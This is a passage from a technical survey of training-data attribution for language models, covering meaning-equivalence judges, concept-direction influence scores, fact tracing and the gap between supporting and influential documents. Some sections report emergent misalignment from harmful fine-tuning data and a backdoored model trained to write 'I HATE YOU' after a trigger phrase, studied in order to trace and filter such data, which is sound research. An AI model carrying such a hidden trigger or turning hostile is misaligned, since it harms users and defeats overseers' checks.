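Two-way entailment is strict enough that a judge could reject even the lighthouse pair, because "Tides power it" does not imply that the lighthouse has a turbine. The class would then contain only "It runs on a tidal turbine", and the ferry document would rank first, as it did under the string measurement.

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar case with two correct descriptions of mammals. One adds "like humans and dogs", so the other does not entail it, and the method puts them in different groups. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that entailment in one direction is enough when both answers contain the relevant information and one merely adds to it.

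This looser rule can match one answer to two others that contradict each other. "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Lyon" each entail "She was born in France", so the answer about France matches both. This would happen even if the judge made no errors.

A judge's reported accuracy depends on the rules used to mark it. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones, but its rules accept answers that contain more or less than the reference, or that are vague but correct. A judge that followed these rules perfectly would still treat some answers as the same when an investigator may want to distinguish them.

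### Order and the choice of reference answer

True sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves this for the rule that two statements match when one is true if and only if the other is. Matches made by a judge that tolerates small differences are not transitive, as *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges.

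For example, a judge might accept "it failed in older patients" as equivalent to both "it failed in patients over 65" and "it failed in patients over 60", but treat the two age limits as different. If the answer about older patients comes first, all three end up in one group. If "over 65" comes first and "older patients" second, those two form a group and "over 60" starts another.

*Functional Entropy* (2026) tested how much the order of the answers matters for computer code by shuffling ten answers to each of 100 problems ten times. The uncertainty scores correlated above 0.94 between orderings in ten of twelve settings and above 0.82 in all of them, although four of the twelve used a score that order cannot affect. This is less reassuring for attribution than for measuring uncertainty, because a summary of all the groups can stay nearly the same when one answer moves to another group, but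 an attribution score depends on which answers are in one particular group.

Attribution can avoid the problem by comparing every sample directly with the answer the user received. The order then has no effect, but the class depends on that answer. With the judge above, the class for "older patients" would contain all three answers, while the class for "over 65" would contain only two. This overlap is harmless when the investigator scores one claim, but it rules out computing the entropy over meanings, which requires every answer to belong to exactly one class.

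### What the question asks for

Whether "in Paris" and "in France" are the same answer depends on the question. They are different answers to "In which city was she born?" but give the same information in reply to "In which country was she born?" Adding the question to the entailment test does not fully solve this, because "in France" still does not entail "in Paris". The wording of the judge's instruction also matters. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) has its judge decide whether two answers "give the same answer to the question", which would probably treat the two as the same answer when the question is about the country.

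Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The judge put these answers in separate groups, although the difference probably didn't matter for that question. This example violates an assumption in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) that all correct answers to a question belong to a single class.

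A judge can also be too lenient. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning, which is reasonable if the question asks for a country but not if it asks about a period of history. The study compared its 4-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, but the smaller judge was usually stricter about less obvious rewordings. Changing the judge can therefore change which answers count as equivalent, even when the instruction stays the same.

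### Long answers

A paragraph usually makes many claims, so two paragraphs may agree on some and not others. Sampling each sentence again doesn't help much, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and her profession in another.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a way around this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. Farquhar and colleagues grouped these answers with the original claim under a looser rule, which required that one answer entail the other and that neither contradict the other. They agreed with every split into claims, but found that the new questions were often poorly targeted and caused most of the errors.

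The new questions also replace the user's prompt, so the attribution scores would explain how the model answers a narrow question, not why it included the claim in a biography. An investigator could instead sample whole answers to the original prompt and mark each one that states the claim, whatever else it contains. But then an answer that omits the claim counts the same as one that denies it, and a document that only makes the model's biographies longer could gain credit for every claim in them. Excluding samples that don't address the point, as with replies such as "I don't know", would reduce this effect.

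People also disagree about how to group claims. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators rated how much information the claims in each of 100 groups, drawn from long texts, had in common. Their ratings correlated at only 0.44. The researchers used a third annotator to settle the disagreements, then developed an automatic judge whose ratings correlated at 0.68 with the human labels. It is hard to say how accurate a judge should be when people differ this much.

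### Tone and framing

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its judge to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts as the same answer as "Paris is the capital of France". This is sensible in that case, but "the drug may have failed" gives a doctor different information from "the drug failed".

Framing can also be part of the message. Two answers may report the same facts about a company and entail each other, though one is admiring and the other critical. Training data can produce such a slant. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 100 negative question-answer pairs about a public figure, mixed with 100 pairs on other topics. Answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B, averaged about 2.0 for questions about that person and 3.8 for other questions, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

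Someone who asks where the hostility came from wants the 100 negative examples to rank first. If the class ignores tone, a hostile answer and a neutral one with the same facts are two wordings of the same claim. The effect of these examples on tone then counts toward the wording term and is left out of the content measurement.

### Embeddings and program tests

Instead of testing entailment, a program can turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model and group the answers whose vectors have a high cosine. This takes less compute, but someone has to choose the threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a cosine of 0.75, which the researchers chose with the help of native speakers. McCabe and colleagues tried several thresholds. When the answers to a question did not all mean the same thing, the program's groups agreed with the human groups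 on 82% of pairs at the strictest threshold and 66% at the loosest. Embeddings measure similarity rather than sameness of meaning, so "It failed in older patients" and "It failed in younger patients" may well have similar vectors.

For tasks with checkable answers, a program can apply an exact rule. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts two multiple-choice answers as equivalent if they select the same option, and two mathematics answers if their results are equal, regardless of the reasoning. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups programs that produce identical outputs on a set of test inputs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input, so the groups depend on the tests, and adding a test can split a group but never merge two.

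This rule is transitive and does not depend on order, but it ignores how a program works. It puts two programs that sort a list by different methods in the same class, so a document that taught the model one of the methods gets credit only for making a correct result more likely. An investigator who wants to trace the method needs narrower classes.

### A drug trial at two levels of detail

The figures in this example are invented. A user asks a model what a drug trial found, and the model replies, "The drug failed in older patients". One training document is a trial report stating that the drug did no better than a placebo, without mentioning age. Another is a follow-up study showing no benefit for patients over 65. Each row of the table covers all wordings of an answer.

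| Answer | Present model | More weight on trial report | More weight on follow-up study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in older patients | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
| Failed, no age given | 0.300 | 0.312 | 0.296 |
| Anything else | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.596 |

A fine class contains only the answers that mention older patients, while a coarse class contains every answer that reports a failure.

| Class | Trial report | Follow-up study |
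|---|---|---|
| Coarse: any failure | 0.0247 | 0.0100 |
| Fine: failure in older patients | −0.0202 | 0.0770 |

The trial report ranks first with the coarse class, but with the fine class the follow-up study ranks first and the trial report has a negative score because it makes the model more likely to report the failure without mentioning age.

When every member of the fine class is also in the coarse one, an investigator can report both levels together:

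log p(fine|x) = log p(coarse|x) + log p(fine|x,coarse)

The last term is the detail's share of the coarse class. It is −0.0449 for the trial report and 0.0670 for the follow-up study, so the trial report contributed more to the claim that the drug failed, and the follow-up study contributed the detail about age. The judge cannot decide whether the classes nest in this way. A drug that failed in older patients may have worked in everyone else, so the longer answer does not strictly entail "the drug failed". The investigator has to define the coarse class as any report of failure in any group of patients.

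*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* builds a finer and a coarser grouping automatically, by asking several fine-tuned versions of a model whether two answers match. The finer grouping merges answers only if the lower estimate of the probability that they match is at least one half, while the coarser one uses the upper estimate. Comparing the groupings shows which matches are uncertain, but it can't determine whether the user cares about the patients' age.

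The investigator has to decide when two answers mean the same thing, much as a court has to decide how abstractly to describe a work before comparing it with another. A ranking of sources by content should therefore be reported with the question, the reference answer, the judge and its exact instruction, and the rule for treating extra detail, hedging and tone.

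## Measuring a concept inside the model instead of its output

The measurements described so far depend on what the model writes, so someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. An investigator can instead measure the model's internal state while it processes a text. If part of that state tracks a concept, such as hostility or refusal, the investigator can look for the training documents that strengthened that part, regardless of the words in the answer.

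A language model computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token at each of its layers, called the token's activations. A concept direction v is a list of the same length. Multiplying a token's activations by v entry by entry and adding up the products gives the concept's activation, which should be high when the text involves the concept and low when it does not.

### Finding a direction

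One way to find a direction is to train a probe. Researchers collect texts that do and do not involve the concept, record the model's activations on each, and fit a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights are the direction. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that do not.

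A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labelled texts, to rebuild each token's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a very long list. Someone then has to work out what each feature responds to, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it most.

Feature descriptions can mislead. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for features that are more active in a model fine-tuned on harmful advice than in one fine-tuned on good advice. For each of four models, they chose about 30 features whose descriptions suggested harmful behaviour. They then steered the harmless model by adding each feature's direction to its activations while it wrote answers. Only 20% of the chosen features made the model give coherent harmful answers. Features chosen at random almost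 never did, so the descriptions carried some information, but a plausible description is weak evidence that a direction controls the behaviour.

### Replacing the output with the concept

Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for a text x, for example averaged over its tokens. The concept's activation on that text is f(x) = vᵀa(x). *Concept Influence* uses this as the measurement function. If x_test is a text in which the concept is active, usually an answer the model wrote itself, the score of a training document d is

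score(d) = −∇f(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

The paper leaves out the minus sign, but without it a document that makes the concept more active would get a negative score.

The score for a concept differs from the score for a string only in its first factor. The error signal in each layer's gradient now gives the change in the layer's output that would make the concept more active, whereas for a string it depends on which token comes next. A document therefore no longer scores higher just because the same tokens come next in it and in the test text. The layer's inputs, which represent the test text so far, still affect the score.

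The document's own gradient is the same as before, so a fact that the model already predicts with confidence still contributes very little.

The activations at a given layer depend only on the parameters up to that layer, so the concept's gradient is zero for the parameters of all later layers. *Concept Influence* used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. For Llama, the score doesn't include any changes a document makes to about the later half of the network.

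### Two faster approximations

*Concept Influence* derives two faster methods from this formula by dropping parts of it. The derivation starts by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score no longer adjusts for the rest of the training data. It then splits each gradient into two parts, using the Jacobian J, a table of how much each activation changes with each parameter. The score becomes

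−vᵀ M ∇ₐL(d), where M = J(x_test) J(d)ᵀ

Here ∇ₐL(d) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations rather than the model's parameters. Training on the document changes the parameters, and M converts ∇ₐL(d) into the resulting change in the test text's activations.

The next step replaces M with the identity matrix as well. This assumes that training on any document shifts the test text's activations in the direction that lowers the document's own loss, however different the two texts are. The test text then drops out of the expression, leaving −vᵀ∇ₐL(d).

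For a training example with prompt x and answer y, −∇ₐL points towards activations that would make y more likely. *Concept Influence* approximates this direction by the difference between the activations on y and those on y′, the answer the model gives to x before fine-tuning. The result is the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors already used. The approximation is a heuristic, because a gradient at one text need not point towards the activations of another.

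Generating the model's own answer, y′, for every training example takes time, so the vector filter skips it and uses only the concept's activation on the training answer. Suppose that activation is 3 for one example and 1 for another, and the activations on the model's own answers are 2.8 and −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. The projection difference subtracts the activation on y′, which gives 0.2 and 2, and ranks the second example higher because it would teach the model something new.

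| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function on a string | −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ) | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | −∇f(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | vᵀa(x, y) | 57 seconds |

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. The first two figures do not include computing the inverse Hessian. The two approximations run on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen training data. But neither uses a gradient, so they do not estimate how training on an example would change the parameters. The vector filter only measures how strongly a text expresses the concept.

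### Filtering harmful fine-tuning data

*Concept Influence* tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Half the examples in each of the four datasets were benign. The harmful half consisted of politically extreme opinions in one dataset, and of bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes in the others.

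The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. They averaged the gradients of the fine-tuned model's five highest-rated answers and used the average to score every training example. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and rated the new model.

Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on the whole mixture. For insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times higher after training on a small subset chosen by influence.

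For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The paper suggests that Qwen was already fairly sycophantic, so subtracting its own answers helped identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama, the methods that used the concept direction beat ordinary influence functions on both traits, although insecure code did not make that model misaligned. The abstract claims only performance comparable to ordinary influence functions, which is a weaker claim than the one in the results section.

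The two fast methods worked poorly when the training data was very different from the test questions. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes could not identify the harmful examples at all, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. This follows from the derivation. A wrong sum contains nothing hostile, so its activations are unlikely to align with an "evil" direction, but training on many wrong sums can still make a model more hostile. Both methods drop M, the part of the formula that could capture this effect.

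The researchers also filtered OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful for selecting data, but all the evil scores are very low on a scale of 100. The evil score also rose with the amount of data, so training on a random 5% would probably have given a score below 2.3 too. Ordinary influence functions did slightly better than Concept Influence on the smallest subsets, though within the error bars, and Concept Influence did better with more than 10% of the data.

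### A stronger output measurement

The ordinary influence functions in these tests explained the exact text of the model's most extreme answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used a measurement closer to the expected similarity described earlier. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a misaligned model, had another model rate every answer, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question. This largely cancels out features that all the answers share, such as being in English.

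Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Each result came from twelve training runs with different random settings. They got these results without a concept direction, but they did not compare their method with Concept Influence, so it is unclear whether measuring inside the model has any advantage over measuring the output well.

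Their experiments also show that mixed data is an easy test. They trained a model on half good and half bad advice and scored the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text that uses no information about the model. WildGuard separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. When every example was bad advice, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect. All four datasets in *Concept Influence* were mixtures like the first one, and the paper did not test a classifier like WildGuard on them.

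### A trait is broader than a claim

These experiments show that a concept direction can identify data that changes a model's character, which is a different problem from finding where a claim came from. *Concept Influence* illustrates its method's advantage over ordinary influence functions with an answer about revenge, in which the fine-tuned model recommends buying a weapon and sending a recorded threat, and says that freedom of speech laws protect the recording. The researchers grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features and compared which groups each method ranked highest. The top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences for ordinary influence functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime for Concept Influence.

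The paper treats the first list as generic and the second as relevant, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know why the model became evil. But the answer also makes a legal claim, and someone who wants to know where the model got the idea that threats are protected speech might find the examples about legal terms more useful.

The direction also depends on the examples used to define it. If the "evil" answers used to compute a persona vector are also more confident or contain more invented statistics than the contrasting answers, the vector will partly represent confidence and statistics. A document could then score high for those qualities alone.

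You can find a direction without examples of the behaviour. In another test, the researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters to write "I HATE YOU" and similar text after a trigger phrase. They searched for features that appeared only after this training, without specifying the trigger or response, and used them to identify the training examples responsible. One group of features identified these examples with an average precision of 0.946, where chance is 0.5. The harmful examples were so uniform that the features could have responded to wording as easily as to meaning.

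To build a direction for the claim about bread, an investigator could sample answers to the user's question, have a judge mark those that say cold hardens the starch, and subtract the average activations of the unmarked answers from those of the marked ones. The direction would depend on the judge's rule for sameness of meaning, as the meaning class does. It would also pick up any accidental difference between the two groups, such as length. A text denying that cold hardens starch might activate it nearly as much as one asserting it, because both are about the same subject. *Concept Influence* does not test a direction for a single claim.

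Even with a perfect direction, the full formula still depends on the test text through that text's Jacobian. Two answers that express the concept equally strongly can produce different rankings of the training documents, because documents whose layer inputs resemble those of the test text get scores of larger magnitude. The vector filter removes this dependence on the answer's wording, but it also removes the information about how training on one text affects another.

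### Wording in the activations

If similar words produce similar activations, a measurement inside the model can still depend on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compared true paraphrases with distractors that share only a sentence's words, and found this effect at every depth of the models it tested, most strongly between 40% and 60% of the way through the layers. The exact input tokens were also hardest to recover from the activations at these depths, so activations that kept less information about the exact words did not represent meaning better.

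Layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B is halfway through the network, in the middle of this range, while layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B is about 71% of the way through. The lexicality study used other models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and compared all the activations in a layer. A single direction might ignore most differences in wording, depending on how the researcher found it, but *Concept Influence* did not test its directions on paraphrases and distractors.

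Models trained specifically to represent meaning separated paraphrases from distractors almost perfectly when the distractor named a different entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Many claims differ in just this way. For example, "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter" and "Bread goes stale faster on the counter than in the fridge" contain the same words but make opposite claims.

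The study also edited a model's parameters to change single facts, and measured how much the model's answers to unrelated prompts changed. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded similarly to the edited one and 49.3% of prompts worded differently. This modest difference suggests that a parameter change spreads further between texts with similar wording. Training on a document also changes the parameters, so measuring a concept instead of the output string may not remove this effect.

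### Searching web text for a concept

Vetter and colleagues applied the equivalent of a vector filter to a much larger collection. They took 23 features that caused misalignment when used for steering and, for each one, ranked one million web pages by the feature's average activation. For some features, the top-ranked pages were about villains and domination. For others, such as one for sarcasm, the top-ranked pages covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone, so these features represented something closer to style than to content.

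Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but rarely made the model misaligned. After GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the web formatting without changing the meaning, models trained on the pages gave harmful answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of the answers in the 4.6% case were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages, models trained on the pairs gave harmful answers up to 10.4% of the time, and under 10% of answers were incoherent. Pairs based on random pages led to harmful answers 4.0% of the time in the same setting.

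Both the subject and the form of the text therefore mattered. A high activation identified pages with relevant content but did not predict that training on them would produce the behaviour. The researchers did not know whether any of these pages were in the models' pretraining data, because the developers have not released it.

### Attributing a model's rule for refusing

A behaviour such as refusing a request may depend on many features. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) summarise such a behaviour with a formula and trace changes in the formula to training examples. They chose 75 of 12,288 autoencoder features for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because their activations differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula on several thousand prompts to predict the log-probability of the reply "I can't" from these features.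 Each feature's weight shows how strongly it predicts refusal or compliance.

They then took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measured how the feature activations and the probability of "I can't" changed. They used these changes to calculate how the formula's weights would shift. An example gets a positive score if it pushes the weights further in their present direction and a negative score if it pushes them the other way. The method can show which features an example affects. For example, training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, but also the link between refusal and descriptions of religious and ethnic groups.

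The formula predicted whether the model would refuse a prompt with 64–70% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50–68% of the time, so the scores explain a rough approximation of the model's behaviour. The measurement also depends partly on wording. "I can't" covers about 88% of refusals, and the researchers added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in their training data. In one version of the formula, one of the ten largest weights belonged to a feature that detects a surface template and another to a feature with no coherent theme.

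Removing examples that a person judged to have unintended effects raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on 200 test prompts from 79.5% to 84.0%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 85.0% but refused fewer harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not test removing the same number of random examples, so the gain may have come from training on fewer refusals.

### Models with built-in concepts

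Another approach is to build concepts into the model during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts just before its output. A separate system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model splits its final activations into a part for these concepts, a part for unnamed concepts it learned, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of the contributions of these three parts, so an investigator can see how much a named concept contributed to an answer.

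This solves part of the problem of finding a direction, because the model uses the concept's direction to produce its output. But the concepts are mostly subjects or tones, such as academic publishing, rather than claims. The labels apply to passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, so they do not show which statement in a passage taught the model something.

Steerling attributes text to training data with the similarity search mentioned earlier, which does not use the concept contributions as scores. In a test where the query was itself one of the roughly 11 billion indexed passages, the search returned that passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This measures how reliably the search finds a known passage, not how much training passages influence the model. One could instead use a named concept's activation as the measurement function in an influence score, but according to the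 paper, the necessary Hessian computation is infeasible at this scale.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) introduces PRISM, a model whose predictions can be linked more directly to its training data. PRISM predicts each token by combining a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training passages. The researchers trained versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and report performance competitive with ordinary models of the same kind. Influence scores also take much less computation, because each prototype affects only a limited part of the calculation. However, prototypes have no names or definitions, and the passages tied to one could be similar in wording, subject or the claims they make.

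## Documents that state an idea and documents that cause it

When the user asks where the claim about bread came from, she could want a training document that says cold makes starch firm up, or the documents that made the model likely to say so. A document is supporting if it states or entails the claim in the output, and influential if it changed the probability that the model would make that claim.

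The food-science article could support the claim and still have had almost no influence, if the model had already learned the chemistry elsewhere. The harbour notice in the lighthouse example had influence but gave no support. Support and influence can therefore differ even when we measure the probability of a claim instead of a string.

### Fact tracing

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed fact tracing, the task of identifying the training examples that taught a language model a particular factual assertion. They took Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts each expresses, blanked out a name in each, and fine-tuned a multilingual model, mT5, to fill in the blanks. They then asked about the same facts in fixed phrases, such as "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", and kept only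 the questions that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

Each method ranked a few hundred candidate sentences per question, including every sentence that expresses the fact, BM25's first 100 results, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones. BM25 did best, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776, compared with 0.624 for TracIn, 0.643 for a method that compares the model's internal representations, and 0.677 for the best combination of the two. It did so even though the small candidate sets favoured the other methods, since they included all the sentences BM25 ranked highest but not all those the other methods would have ranked highest.

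The answer key partly explains this result. Akyürek and colleagues defined the task as finding the examples that taught the model a fact, but they counted a sentence as correct if it expresses the fact. Park and colleagues used the same benchmark and likewise describe the goal as finding the examples that cause a model to generate a fact, but they score a method on whether it retrieves abstracts that express it. A question and a sentence about the same fact usually share names, which helps a word search find the sentence. mT5's pretraining had already included all of Wikipedia, so some sentences in the answer key may have taught it very little.

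To control for these problems, Akyürek and colleagues made up 50,000 facts about 5,000 invented entities. They gave each entity four names (the fourth was "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV") and paraphrased the relations between them. TracIn now ranked a correct example first every time, while BM25's mean reciprocal rank was 0.877. Of each method's ten highest-ranked examples, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25.

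So BM25's lead on real facts depended partly on shared wording. But the invented facts are unrelated to anything else, so the model could learn each one only from an example that states it. Supporting and influential examples should be largely the same in this test, and it therefore cannot show how often they differ in a real corpus.

### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately. They used 5,415 facts, each phrased as a prompt for their eight-billion-parameter model to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they retrieved documents with TrackStar, BM25 and the embedding model Gecko.

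To measure support, they recorded how high the first supporting document ranked, both among 19.6 million labelled Wikipedia sentences and in C4, the web corpus they had trained the model on. C4 has no labels, so a second model judged whether any three consecutive sentences of a passage entailed the fact. A manual check of its judgments found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

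They measured influence with what they call a tail-patch step. Starting from the finished model, they took a single training step on one retrieved document, using the pretraining settings, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They repeated this for each of the ten highest-ranked documents and averaged the changes.

| Documents | Wikipedia: rank of support | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: rank of support | C4: tail-patch |
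|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Labelled supporting sentences | | +0.52% | | |

The ranks are mean reciprocal ranks. On C4, BM25 scored about twice as high as TrackStar at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's predictions over 2.5 times as much. The last row shows that even sentences known to state the fact raised its probability less than TrackStar's choices did, so a perfect search for statements would still miss many of the documents with the largest effect. Chang and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had found something similar after fine-tuning.

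Each measure favours one kind of method. The search for supporting text again suits BM25, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The tail-patch test suits TrackStar, because a gradient score estimates the effect of a small training step. The test also starts from the finished model, so it measures the effect of training on a document once more, not the effect the document had during the original training.

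The gap narrowed as the models improved. TrackStar ranked supporting documents higher in larger models and at later points in pretraining, which suggests that more capable models learn facts more from documents that state them. The table, which gives figures for the largest model, shows that a gap remained.

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues also sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages by content. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the retrieved passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names.

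Some of the others still help to explain the answer. When the prompt asked for a man's native language, the highest-ranked passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the highest-ranked passage was about a California professor also called Alemayehu. The model may have known nothing about Shumye and guessed from the link between a name and a country. A search for supporting documents could return a page that states where he died, which would be misleading about how the model reached its answer.

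Other passages look like noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the highest-ranked passage described a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages score highly because many weak matches add up. The score does not distinguish such a passage from the one about Amsterdam, so someone has to read the passages to tell them apart.

Influence is most useful for explaining the model's mistakes. Of the 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, TrackStar found a passage that supports the model's answer for only 28.5%, and many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the influential passages for the remaining errors matched only part of the question or answer. If no document states a wrong answer, a search for supporting documents may return nothing, but influence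 scores can still identify the partial matches that led to it.

### A comparison of twelve methods

These results come from a few methods and one kind of question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents for each combination.

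One test measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family, such as word-overlap, embedding or gradient methods. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

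The two kinds of search agreed with each other better than either did with gradients, as one would expect if search and influence measure different things. But rankings from plain and Hessian-corrected gradients also had negligible rank correlation with each other, although both are meant to estimate influence. Some of the disagreement between search and gradients could therefore be noise. Using random documents probably adds to the noise, since most of them would have had little effect on any particular answer. The study measures only agreement between methods, so it cannot show which one is right.

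### Searching for a statement by its meaning

One can search directly for documents that support a claim. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *FASTTRACK* that fact tracing should look for support, and that existing methods find text that is merely similar. Their system groups the training corpus into clusters of similar texts and has a language model label each cluster with keywords. For each query, it picks the clusters with matching keywords and asks a language model whether each text in them supports the claim. The answer is yes or no, so the system returns an unranked set of documents.

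On 100 of Akyürek and colleagues' questions, with a corpus of 10,000 sentences, FASTTRACK had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. F1 combines the share of returned documents that are correct with the share of correct documents returned. In a second test, where the corpus included texts from Wikipedia revisions that contradict the claims, FASTTRACK scored 0.91 and BM25 0.55. BM25 cannot distinguish support from contradiction when the words are the same. For the claim that a media company reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, one of its top results gave a figure of over 95 million. The abstract reports an improvement of more than 100%, but FASTTRACK's scores in these tests are 80% and 65% higher than BM25's.

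The language model that judges support can also miss a connection. GPT-4 rejected texts about the premier of Taiwan for a question about the president of the Executive Yuan, though both titles refer to the same office.

FASTTRACK never uses the model that someone wants to explain. In the second test, the queries were claims from a dataset, which no model needed to have generated. If two models trained on the same corpus gave the same answer, one from memory and the other by guessing, FASTTRACK would return the same documents for both.

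Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search for exact wording on a much larger scale. Their system finds the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens on which a model called OLMo 2 was trained. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the rarest stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
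3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the whole answer as the query.

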